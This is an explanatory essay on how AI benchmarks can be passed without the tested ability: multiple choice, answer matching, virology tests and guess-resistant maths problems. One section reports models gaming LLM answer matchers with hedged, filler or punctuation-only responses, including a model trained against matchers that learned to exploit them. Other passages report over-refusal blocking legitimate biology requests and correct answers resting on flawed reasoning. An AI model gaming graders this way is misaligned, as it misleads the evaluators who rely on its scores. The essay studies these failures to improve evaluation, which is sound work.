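Ordinary multiple choice does badly mainly because it produces many false positives, where a model gets credit for a problem it can't solve. Another method compares likelihoods, choosing the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. This removes the chance to study the options, but the result gives almost no information about whether the model can solve the problem, possibly because the method leaves no room for the working that modern models rely on.

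Judging each option separately removes the guarantee that one of them is right. The model passes only if it accepts the right option and rejects all the others. This method gave the model an overall score of about 50%, close to the true score, which answer matching put at about 52%. But with scores near 50%, a π of 0.43 means that roughly 28% of responses got the wrong mark. The wrong passes and wrong fails happened to nearly cancel out, and there is no reason to expect that with another model or test.

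A multiple-response question applies the same idea within one question. It presents several statements, any number of which may be true, and the system passes only if it judges every one correctly. The Virology Capabilities Test, a biology benchmark, uses this format. With five statements there are 32 possible responses, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. But a guesser who uses style cues to judge about 70% of statements correctly, independently of each other, will pass 17% of the questions. The format also penalizes partial knowledge, since someone who is right about 90% of statements will pass only 59% of the questions.

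Adding "none of the above" is meant to stop a test-taker from settling for the most plausible option. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tried this on 28 models with questions from MMLU. Scores hardly changed when the new option replaced a wrong answer, but fell by 30% to 50% when it replaced the right one. DeepSeek-V3's score, for example, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. People have the same difficulty. In one study of students that Tam and colleagues cite, the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.42.

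Some of the fall reflects how willing a model is to choose "none of the above", so it doesn't measure only the share of answers that had depended on recognising the right option. After training on such questions, a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 29% to 58% when "none of the above" was right but fell from 64% to 55% when it was wrong, which suggests the training had largely made the model readier to choose that option. When Raman and colleagues hid the questions, reasoning models were too ready to choose it. They did so 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time, apparently because they suspected a trick.

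Adding "none of the above" also creates a new way to pass without knowing the answer. If a question asks for the largest prime below 1,000 and offers 990, 995, 996 and "none of the above", a test-taker can rule out the three numbers by their last digits and pass without finding 997. In some questions, "none of the above" cannot replace the right answer. If it replaces "a fetus", the remaining option "an embryo" becomes arguably correct, because an embryo develops into a fetus.

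The most promising fix that keeps the answer options is to show them late. Raman and colleagues had the model reason its way to an answer from the question alone, then showed it the options and let it reply with only a single letter. Scores obtained this way remained a good guide to how well models answered without options. However, most reasoning models cannot reply without reasoning again, which gives them a chance to study the options. The researchers could turn this reasoning off in the Qwen3 models but not in most of the others.

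### Hiding the options altogether

Answer matching never shows the options to the model being tested. An evaluator can convert a multiple-choice benchmark as follows:

1. Remove questions that make no sense without their options or that have more than one right answer.
2. Give the model each remaining question and let it reason freely, but keep only the final answer that it marks as such.
3. Give a second model, the matcher, the question, this final answer and the reference answer, which is the text of the originally correct option.
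4. Ask the matcher whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question, and count the response as a pass if they do.

The matcher only has to recognise that 0.5 metres and 50 centimetres are equal, or that two phrases name the same disease. It doesn't have to solve the problem, which explains why a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters did so well on MATH. DeepSeek v3, which is hundreds of times larger, reached 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 when it had to judge answers without the reference.

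MATH answers are mostly numbers and formulas, which a program can compare, so Chandak and colleagues also ran a harder test. They hand-graded about 800 responses from each of two other benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). Two annotators graded independently, using web searches and calculators. The best matchers agreed with an annotator about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other. Judges without the reference answer did much worse, and more than 80% of the strongest judge's errors were wrong answers marked correct.

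Hiding the options lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points across the models on the GPQA-Diamond questions that worked without options, and the best model in the study scored 60%. It also changed the rankings on MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1 dropped well down, while small commercial models such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. The researchers suggest that companies tune such models for conversation, where nobody supplies a list of answers.

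Removing bad questions from a multiple-choice test has had much less effect on rankings. *BenchMarker* ranked ten models in the same order with and without the questions that contained shortcuts, and *Judging by the Cover* found a rank correlation of 0.92 between the full TruthfulQA and its cleaned version. A flaw that helps every model equally doesn't change their order. But the gap between how well a model chooses answers and how well it produces them seems to vary across models, and deleting a few bad questions cannot reveal that.

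Many questions are lost in the conversion. An automatic filter kept about 5,500 of the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. Annotators then reviewed a sample of 800 of these and accepted only 493 as specific enough and having a single answer. GPQA-Diamond kept a larger share, 126 of its 198 questions. Law, psychology and history shrank the most, so a converted benchmark gives more weight to science and mathematics than the original did.

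Matching also carries over any mistake in the reference answer, and it does not suit tasks such as translation or proof writing, where good responses can differ completely.

### Can a model fool the matcher?

In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could pass by giving vague answers or several answers at once, which Chandak and colleagues had not tested. They told two models to pad their answers, to hedge and offer several answers when unsure, or to put the right answer first and contradict it later. These tactics lowered the average score with three of the four matchers; the exception was a very small one.

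Marking each response right or wrong was safer than giving partial credit. On GPQA-Diamond, hedging turned a fail into a pass on at most 9% of questions, but with partial credit it raised the mark on 13% to 49%. The choice of matcher mattered more than the tactics. Gemma 2 2B gave far higher scores than the other matchers and sometimes passed every response in a group, including ordinary ones. The study tried only simple attacks that used the same instructions for every question, so it offers little evidence about a model that can learn what a particular matcher accepts.

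Some matchers even pass responses that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o passed up to 35% of responses consisting only of punctuation. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) suggests how this can happen. Its grader rejected more than 90% of junk answers, but it sometimes read the content of the reference answer into an almost empty response and marked it correct.

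A matcher can be highly accurate on ordinary answers and still accept empty or filler responses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested seven matchers. The six whose accuracy they measured were right on 93% to 99% of ordinary answers, yet several of the seven often accepted empty or filler responses. The researchers then trained a small model using matchers as the only source of reward. The model exploited one matcher with 98% accuracy in all three of its runs on hard problems, but exploited a related matcher with 93% accuracy in only one. When the researchers added a rule to block a single filler response, the model found another in all four runs where they tried this.

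These results matter more for training than for a one-off evaluation. The researchers had taught the model to produce filler some of the time. Before that, only 19 of its 174,760 responses were filler, so a matcher that accepted them all would have raised the model's score by only about 0.01 percentage points. The risk grows if developers train a model against the same matcher that later marks its test.

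Some matchers already resist filler answers. xVerify accepted each kind of filler on no more than 0.4% of problems, and the models trained in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* to resist such responses accepted almost none. Before using a matcher, an evaluator should test it on empty, vague and contradictory answers as well as ordinary ones.

### The case for keeping multiple choice

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber argue in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* for moving to formats in which models construct and explain their answers, partly because users rarely give a model a list of options. But multiple choice has practical advantages over answer matching. It can be marked without a second model, so anyone can repeat the marking years later and get the same result from the same responses. A developer who disputes a score can argue about the question or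 the reference answer, but not about how the grader read the response. With answer matching, the evaluator has to fix and publish the matching model and its instructions, and a commercial model may be withdrawn.

Multiple choice is also immune to every attack on the matcher described above, because grading it only requires comparing strings. Chandak and colleagues therefore suggest reporting both scores. If a model does well only with the matcher, someone should read its answers. A model's multiple-choice score probably overstates what it can do without the options if it does well only when it can see them.

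## What do biology question sets show about laboratory ability?

Biology evaluators still rely heavily on question sets because directly testing whether an AI model can help someone grow cells or assemble DNA requires a laboratory experiment, which takes people, equipment and weeks of work. With the most worrying organisms, the experiment itself would be dangerous. Evaluators can easily rerun a question set on each new model and compare the scores. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) counted the evaluations of biological risk that developers had recently reported. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

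Much laboratory skill is also tacit, meaning people learn it from practice and from colleagues and seldom write it down. Written questions can test some of it, such as working out from a photograph why an experiment failed, but not whether someone can keep a dish of cells free of bacteria while handling it.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tries to measure the part of tacit knowledge that can be put into a question. Each question describes a practical problem in a virology lab and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed the test, reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer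 with a web search. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio also left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

Evaluators can set the same questions as ordinary multiple choice, as multiple-response questions or as open questions marked against a rubric. SecureBio recommends the multiple-response version, where a blind guess has a 1 in 32 chance of judging five independent statements correctly.

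An informed guesser does better because the statements are rarely independent. Someone who suspects that exactly two of the five are true has ten combinations to choose from. If two of the statements contradict each other, so that exactly one of them must be true, six combinations remain and the chance of guessing correctly rises to 17%. Clues in the statements' length and style can raise it further.

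In 2025 SecureBio gave virologists the questions from a test that matched their specialties. They averaged 22.1%, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Random guessing accounts for little of either result, since the standard correction for a guess rate of 1 in 32 lowers the scores only to 19.6% and 42.0%.

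However, the format may exaggerate the gap. If every question had five statements and a test-taker judged each one independently with accuracy q, the expected score would be q^5. The expert score of 22.1% would then correspond to judging 74% of statements correctly, and the model's 43.8% to judging 85% correctly. The model is still ahead, but scoring twice as high as an expert doesn't mean that it knows twice as much.

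Scores also depend on the reference answers. Each one represents a consensus among a few virologists, so an expert who disagrees with them is marked wrong. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying the consensus and that leading models were surprisingly good at it. This ability is useful, but it is different from being better at rescuing failed experiments. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently gave a different answer from the reference. Determining which answer is right could require an experiment.

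Scores have risen since then. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it outscored every expert who had taken the test. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports even higher scores.

| Test-taker | VCT score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% | SecureBio, 2025 |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio, 2025 |
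| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | SecureBio, April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | Anthropic, September 2026 |

Differences of a few points in this table mean little. Anthropic had recently updated how it runs the test, which reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5. They scored 59% and 56% under the old set-up. Other developers use different versions of the questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses the text-only part of a 279-question version, for which it gives an expert average of 21.1%.

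The models also outscore experts when they aren't shown a list of statements. World Class Biology has 96 open questions about rare expert knowledge, and SecureBio marked free answers against a list of points they had to include and points they had to leave out. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, again ahead of every expert except a specialist who had answered only two questions.

Ho and Berg note that models did worse on the multiple-response version of the VCT than on the multiple-choice or open-ended versions. Producing an answer is usually harder for models than choosing one, but in the multiple-response version a model fails a question if it misjudges a single statement. This extra difficulty does not necessarily make the test more realistic. A researcher with a failed experiment needs one good suggestion, and a model could supply it while misjudging one of five statements.

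### Other biology question sets

Developers often report three older question sets alongside the VCT. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) includes 1,273 biology questions about hazardous knowledge. GPQA, the graduate-level science test, includes a biology section. LAB-Bench covers everyday research tasks such as reading figures, handling DNA sequences and finding mistakes in protocols (the written instructions for an experiment).

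| Question set | Format | Blind guess rate | How much a web search would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology part | Multiple choice, four options | 25% | A lot, since many questions resemble a textbook quiz |
| GPQA, biology part | Multiple choice, four options | 25% | Little, since the writers aimed for questions that resist searching |
| LAB-Bench | Multiple choice, with a varying number of options | Depends on the question | Often a lot, since it builds on published information |
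| VCT | Multiple-response | About 3% with five statements | Little, since SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer this way |

The protocol questions in LAB-Bench present published protocols with errors inserted, which the model has to find. Ho and Berg point out that a real user could look up the correct protocol, and that it is unclear whether the invented errors resemble those that people make. A model with web access could also pass by comparing the altered protocol with the original. OpenAI uses its own open-ended version of these questions, which removes the clues in the answer options, but the original protocols are still online.

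Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. WMDP's creators designed it partly to test methods for making models forget hazardous information. Factual questions suit that purpose well but are less useful for predicting whether a model can help with practical work.

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology benchmarks. Repeated runs make the average score more precise, but lucky guesses still count towards it. From November 2022 to April 2025, the best score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled. Scores on the biology parts of WMDP and MMLU levelled off well below 100%, which Justen attributes partly to errors in the benchmarks. Near that level, a higher score may only reflect more answers that match the question writers' mistakes.

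### The same questions with and without options

In a study from the research organisation RAND, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) compared answer formats directly. They wrote 61 questions about which software would suit a biological task, each in two versions, one with a list of 53 named tools and one without. Seven models with access to web search answered every version three times.

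With 53 options, a blind guess succeeds 1.9% of the time if one tool is acceptable and 5.7% of the time if three are. The list gave only names, though some software names hint at the tool's function.

| Questions | With 53 options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| 32 questions about what a tool does | Six of the seven models scored above 80% | Every model scored slightly lower, many of them still at or near 80% |
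| 29 questions set in a specific design project | Lower than on the first set | Generally lower again |

Hiding the options had a much smaller effect on the first set than on GPQA-Diamond, where it lowered models' scores by more than 20 percentage points. One likely reason is that the answers to RAND's questions are product names, which a model can find by searching, whereas a GPQA answer is often the result of a long calculation. The graders were also more lenient when the list was hidden, accepting any suitable and specific tool, even one that was not among the 53. The comparison may therefore understate how much the list helped.

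For some models, refusals affected the scores more than the format did. The project questions described aims with some potential for harm, and several commercial models often declined to answer them or had their answers blocked by a filter. RAND counted these cases as failures, so a low score on these questions can reflect either a lack of knowledge or refused and blocked answers.

Leaving refused questions out of the calculation creates a different problem, because the remaining questions may be unusually easy or hard. In SecureBio's tests, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of a question set on dangerous human pathogens and outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. We can infer very little from that about which model knows more. SecureBio also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then gave much of the answer anyway. A grader that checks only for the wording of a refusal would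 miss those answers.

### Does good advice lead to good laboratory work?

SecureBio sees high VCT scores as evidence that models can give useful help. The questions cover problems on which virologists expect people to get stuck without an experienced colleague, so a model that answers them well can give some of the help that colleague would. SecureBio accepts to some degree that a beginner would not know enough to ask such questions, but argues that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to that point. When SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken the test, almost all expected large productivity gains from a model that matched their own scores, though none of them was yet using one at work.

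The opposing argument is that a lack of advice may not be what holds people back. Ho and Berg note that question sets leave out physical skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Question sets also leave out persistence, since a question ends after one answer while an experiment may fail for weeks. Suppose a project has three stages, with success rates of 50%, 50% and 10%, and the last depends entirely on manual skill. The chance of completing all three is 2.5%. Advice that guaranteed success in the first two stages would quadruple that chance, but only to 10%.

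Ho and Berg suspect that some sceptics overstate the importance of physical skill, because virologists discussing these risks do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. Their main point is that a model probably adds little risk if it fails even simplified questions, but passing them does not establish that it would be useful in practice. This seems right, and it means that only experiments with people can settle how much a high score matters.

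### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals and safety training but no protocols. The researchers chose the AI models, which included o3, partly for their scores on the VCT and on protocol questions.

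Passing by luck was almost impossible, because instruments measured the samples that participants handed in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know whether each one came from someone with or without AI models. The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

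This result rules out a very large effect. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group would succeed. At that rate, about 31 people in the AI group would have succeeded, but only four did. The models available in mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

The trial does not exclude a substantial relative effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of about 2.1 that the researchers had planned for. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

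Partial progress provides more information than the final pass rate. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Together, the results fit a modest benefit better than none.

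Several things could explain the gap between the models' test scores and the participants' results. In a VCT question, an expert has already noticed what matters, described it in the right terms and often taken a useful photograph. A novice has to do all of that before a model can help, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Novices may also fail to recognise bad advice. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and the AI group requested the correct materials no more often than the internet group did. Lack of effort with the models is a less convincing explanation, since heavier users did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone work teaches things that text does not.

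Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1 support the same conclusion. The model's mistakes included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of the errors, while others carried them into their plans.

A larger sample would not have removed the trial's other limits. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a person working in secret would have to obtain. They also separated the process into individual tasks and simplified some of them. This made the trial easier than a real attempt, but a real attempt might last longer than eight weeks and involve more skilled or more determined people. Models have improved since then, with the best VCT scores rising from 44% to nearly 60%. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how much current models would help, and the researchers warn against treating it as an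 estimate of the worst case.

### How developers use the scores

Developers use these tests to decide how tightly to restrict a model, and they can be wrong in two ways. They may restrict a model that poses little danger, at a cost R to legitimate users, or they may release a dangerous one without enough protection, at a cost M. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it has the lower expected cost when

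p > R / (R + M)

If a missed danger would do 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary restriction, restricting a model makes sense once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. A developer in that position needs good evidence that the model can't help make a weapon before leaving it unrestricted.

Errors that make a model look less able than it is matter most here, because they could hide a danger. They include refusals, poor instructions and graders that reject correct answers. Lucky guesses and clues in the options make a model look more able than it is, which leads evaluators to be more cautious. To avoid underestimating Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards.

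Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%, which is far below the maximum score. Every model in the table above easily passed that mark, so it no longer helps to tell current models apart. In its card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called the test saturated because the model had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, and later scores have confirmed this.

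The VCT is one of several sources of evidence for Anthropic's lower biology threshold, which concerns whether a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has crossed this threshold, and it applies the corresponding safeguards anyway. It used the same reasoning in its 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4, when it said it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. Ho and Berg largely agreed with that decision, although they did not think the tests gave strong evidence that the model could help amateurs make weapons.

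Reflection AI uses a different standard for Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company asks whether Beam adds risk beyond that of comparable open models, and it rated Beam's biological risk as limited. Under this standard, a score well above the expert average need not count against a model if similar models are already available.

Cautious safeguards block some legitimate requests from ordinary users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce mistaken refusals, while continuing to block requests in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes another way to reduce the problem, in which the public version of the model has strong biology safeguards and biomedical organisations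 can apply for access to a less restricted one.

Anthropic relies less on question sets, and more on design tasks and exercises in which experts work with the model, when it decides whether a model has crossed its higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons and whether a model could replace scarce specialists. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges the company to develop new automated tests with outside groups and to run more tests with people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the latest model has not crossed the higher threshold, but wants Anthropic to make clear what results would have led it to conclude otherwise.

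## Can a mathematics problem with a short answer be made guess-proof?

Mathematical ability is easier to test than laboratory skill. A writer can often write a hard problem whose answer is one exact number, which a program can mark instantly. But the program checks only the number, so the writer has to find a question that solvers are very unlikely to get right without doing the mathematics.

### Large, unique and easy to compare

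The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, takes the simplest approach. It has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, so someone who guessed every answer would have about a 1.5% chance of getting at least one right.

When a format accepts only whole numbers, problem writers often have to convert the real answer into one, for example by asking for m + n when the answer is a fraction m/n in lowest terms. This makes marking easy, but no fixed conversion rule protects against a solver who has guessed the original answer. Someone who suspects that a probability is 1/4 will submit 5. Asking for several numbers helps only if the solver has to work out each one separately. If three numbers are independent and each has a one in ten chance of being guessed,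 the chance of guessing all three is one in 1,000, but if a single formula produces all three, the solver only has to guess the formula.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of mostly unpublished problems, allows much more varied answers. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often an integer or an object from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The function can run for up to 30 seconds. A model can therefore submit a number with thousands of digits by writing an expression that produces it. Symbolic objects also make answers easier to compare, because a program can check that √8 and 2√2 are equal.

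The question must also have exactly one right answer. If it asks for a prime above 1,000, a grader that compares responses with one stored prime will reject every other correct answer. Asking for the smallest such prime fixes this, because only 1,009 is correct.

FrontierMath's rules make resistance to guessing more important. A blank answer scores zero, and a model that has used 660,000 of its one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) must submit an answer in its next message, even if it is only a guess. The benchmark caps the chance of guessing a correct answer at 1%, but problem writers did not always keep to this limit. According to a summary on systems-analysis.ru of the original FrontierMath report, reviewers who rechecked 35 problems judged two too easy to guess.

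### A pattern without a proof

Suppose an evaluator asks how many ways 50 dominoes can cover a strip two squares high and 50 squares long. The answer is 20,365,011,074, which nobody will guess blindly. But a few sketches show that strips of length 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 coverings, and that each of these numbers from the third onwards is the sum of the previous two. A solver who spots this and continues the sequence to the 50th term will get the right answer without proving that the pattern holds.

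The proof is short. The right-hand end of a strip of length n holds either one upright domino, which leaves a strip of length n − 1 to cover, or two flat ones, which leave a strip of length n − 2. If T(n) is the number of coverings, then

T(n) = T(n − 1) + T(n − 2)

An evaluator who wanted to know whether the solver could find this argument cannot tell from the submitted number.

The counts for square boards follow no obvious pattern. A 2 × 2 board has 2 coverings, a 4 × 4 board has 36 and a 6 × 6 board has 6,728. But a short program that fills the board row by row can count the 12,988,816 coverings of an 8 × 8 board in under a second. A model might also reproduce that number from its training data, since it appears in many books and websites.

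On a 100 × 100 board, the program fails because there are up to 2^100 ways for the dominoes in one row to stick out into the next. The answer has more than 1,000 digits, and finding it takes a formula that physicists published in 1961 or an equivalent idea. But a solver who remembers the formula can evaluate it within the 30 seconds FrontierMath allows, without knowing why it is true. Each change to the board blocks one shortcut, but the solver still doesn't have to produce a proof.

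Models do extrapolate from small cases. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes Google's model attempting a variant of a public FrontierMath problem about a procedure for sorting lists. The solution required a formula from a 2020 paper, and the solver could either recognise that it applied or derive it again. When Deep Think tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by calculating values for short lists and guessing the general rule. Epoch AI notes that the actual FrontierMath problems are designed to resist this strategy, but that models can be quite adept at it.

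### Other ways around the mathematics

A solver can calculate an answer as a decimal and then recognise the exact expression behind it. For example, adding 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on by computer gives 1.644934…, which matches π²/6. The Python library mpmath, which FrontierMath lets models use, can search for such matches. If a program compares 15 accurate decimal places with a million candidate expressions, the chance of an accidental match is only about one in a billion, so the solver can be almost certain of the answer without being able to derive it. To prevent this, the problem's writer needs an answer that is hard to calculate accurately by direct means or that has no short expression.

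Many problems ask for a largest or smallest value, and the most symmetric case is often a good guess. The largest triangle that fits inside a circle, for example, has three equal sides. A problem writer can look for problems where this guess fails. If x and y are non-negative and add to 1, then x² + y² is smallest when they are equal but largest when one of them is 0.

Computer search is limited in FrontierMath but still useful. A model may run Python code many times, for up to 30 seconds each time, which is enough for roughly a few hundred million simple steps per run. A problem therefore needs far more cases than a model could check in all its runs. Its writer also needs a much faster method than checking every case, since otherwise nobody could calculate the reference answer.

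A solver can also reach the right answer by assuming an unproved statement. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a question asks how many of the even numbers from 4 to 10^18 are sums of two primes. Computers have checked every case up to that limit, so the evaluator knows the answer is 499,999,999,999,999,999. A solver who assumes the conjecture will submit the same number.

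Keeping problems unpublished prevents a model from recalling their answers, but the methods may still be in the literature. Epoch AI points out that a problem's author may not realise this. The authors had rated how much background knowledge, precision and creativity their problems required. Deep Think did worse on problems that required more knowledge or precision (correlations of −0.22 and −0.24), but the creativity rating made much less difference (−0.09), possibly because a model that already knows a method does not have to invent it.

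Mathematicians also look for patterns in small cases and match decimals to formulas, which takes skill to do well. They then try to prove what they have found, and a short answer gives no evidence that a model could prove it.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Epoch AI also gave Deep Think a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A snail has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. If the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the start but remembers where the monster was. The question is how many attempts the snail needs to be sure of getting across, and the answer is surprisingly just 3.

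Deep Think gave this answer in four of its ten tries, always with completely wrong reasoning. It sent the snail down two adjacent columns and then argued that some third attempt must succeed, without describing one. This plan fails if the monsters lie along a diagonal. A grader that compared only final answers would have given the model 40%. The problem was public before the model's training ended, so the answer may have been in its training data. But small answers don't always lead to lucky passes. On another olympiad problem, where the answer was 2, Deep Think gave 1 in nine of ten tries.

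Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such cases systematically in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards for correct final answers only. Four annotators then read its solutions to problems from four benchmarks, including AIME 2024, and sorted the flaws they found in those with right answers into six kinds.

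| Flaw | Example | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out both 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring the rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the right answer after confused working that does not lead to it | 21 |
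| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the size of x without its sign | 15 |

These flaws vary in seriousness. A solver who jumps to the answer after confused working probably hasn't used the ability being tested, but one who makes a harmless sign error probably has, so the total overstates the number of undeserved passes.

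To find out where the miracle steps came from, the researchers made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers to each problem. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, 64 different blind guesses would include the right answer 6.4% of the time. The model had therefore greatly narrowed the possibilities before writing any reasoning.

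Mang and colleagues suspect that memory of the training data is an important reason. The right answer was among the 64 for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. The rates were also similar on AIME and on OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas or sets of numbers. But the researchers acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational, and informed guessing could explain part of it. For an AIME question with the answer 809, the model's candidates included 506, 1,012 and 1,518, which are a quarter, a half and three quarters of 2024, the year of the competition. The right answer is just below two fifths of that number. This looks more like trying simple fractions of a number in the question than remembering the answer. Some of the OlympiadBench answers, such as 2 and 2n − 2, are easy to guess.

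The researchers also compared ordinary pass@k with a stricter version that counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a right answer and sound reasoning. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model scored 26.7% on the strict measure, 31.2 percentage points below its ordinary score of about 58%. Blind guessing with as many attempts would be expected to score 64% on the ordinary measure.

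The strict score can also be too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the reasoning, and a problem counts as solved if Gemini mistakenly accepts just one unsound solution over many attempts. When the researchers instead trained the model with rewards for sound reasoning, the strict score rose to 62.6%, but the gap between the two measures was still 21.3 points.

Stronger models made similar errors. Mang and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates, from 14% to 48%, should not be applied to ordinary tests, because the 32 questions were unusually easy to get right by flawed reasoning. The researchers had chosen questions on which the small model reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. If the questions came from a pool of 300 and GPT-5 answered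 all the others correctly with sound reasoning, about 1% of its right answers would rest on flawed reasoning.

### How often a right answer comes with a valid proof

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, made a fairer comparison with 112 problems not selected in this way. The problems came from MathArena, a collection of short-answer competition problems, and date from 2025, which makes recall less likely. The researchers asked each model for a full solution, kept only solutions with the right final answer, and had people with experience of olympiad mathematics judge whether the proofs were valid.

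Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar scores when only final answers were graded. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by only 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%.

Dekoninck and colleagues also write that only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. This is more likely to be a share of all the problems than a share of o3's right answers, because a share of right answers would mean that o3 lost about 40% of its score, which doesn't fit the reported loss of almost 30%. If the figure covers all the problems, o3 got between 85% and 90% of the final answers right and gave valid proofs for about two thirds of those.

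Some of the loss may come from the judges' mistakes. Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, and the researchers estimate from this that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. At that rate, a model whose proofs were all valid would still appear to lose about 5%, so more than half of Gemini's 8% loss could be grading error. Grading error cannot explain o3's much larger loss.

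A model can reach the correct answer without guessing and still write an invalid proof. It may have worked out a step but left it out of the written solution, or made a slip that did not affect the answer. These cases are false positives if the evaluator wants to measure proof writing, but many are legitimate passes if the goal is only to measure whether the model can find correct answers.

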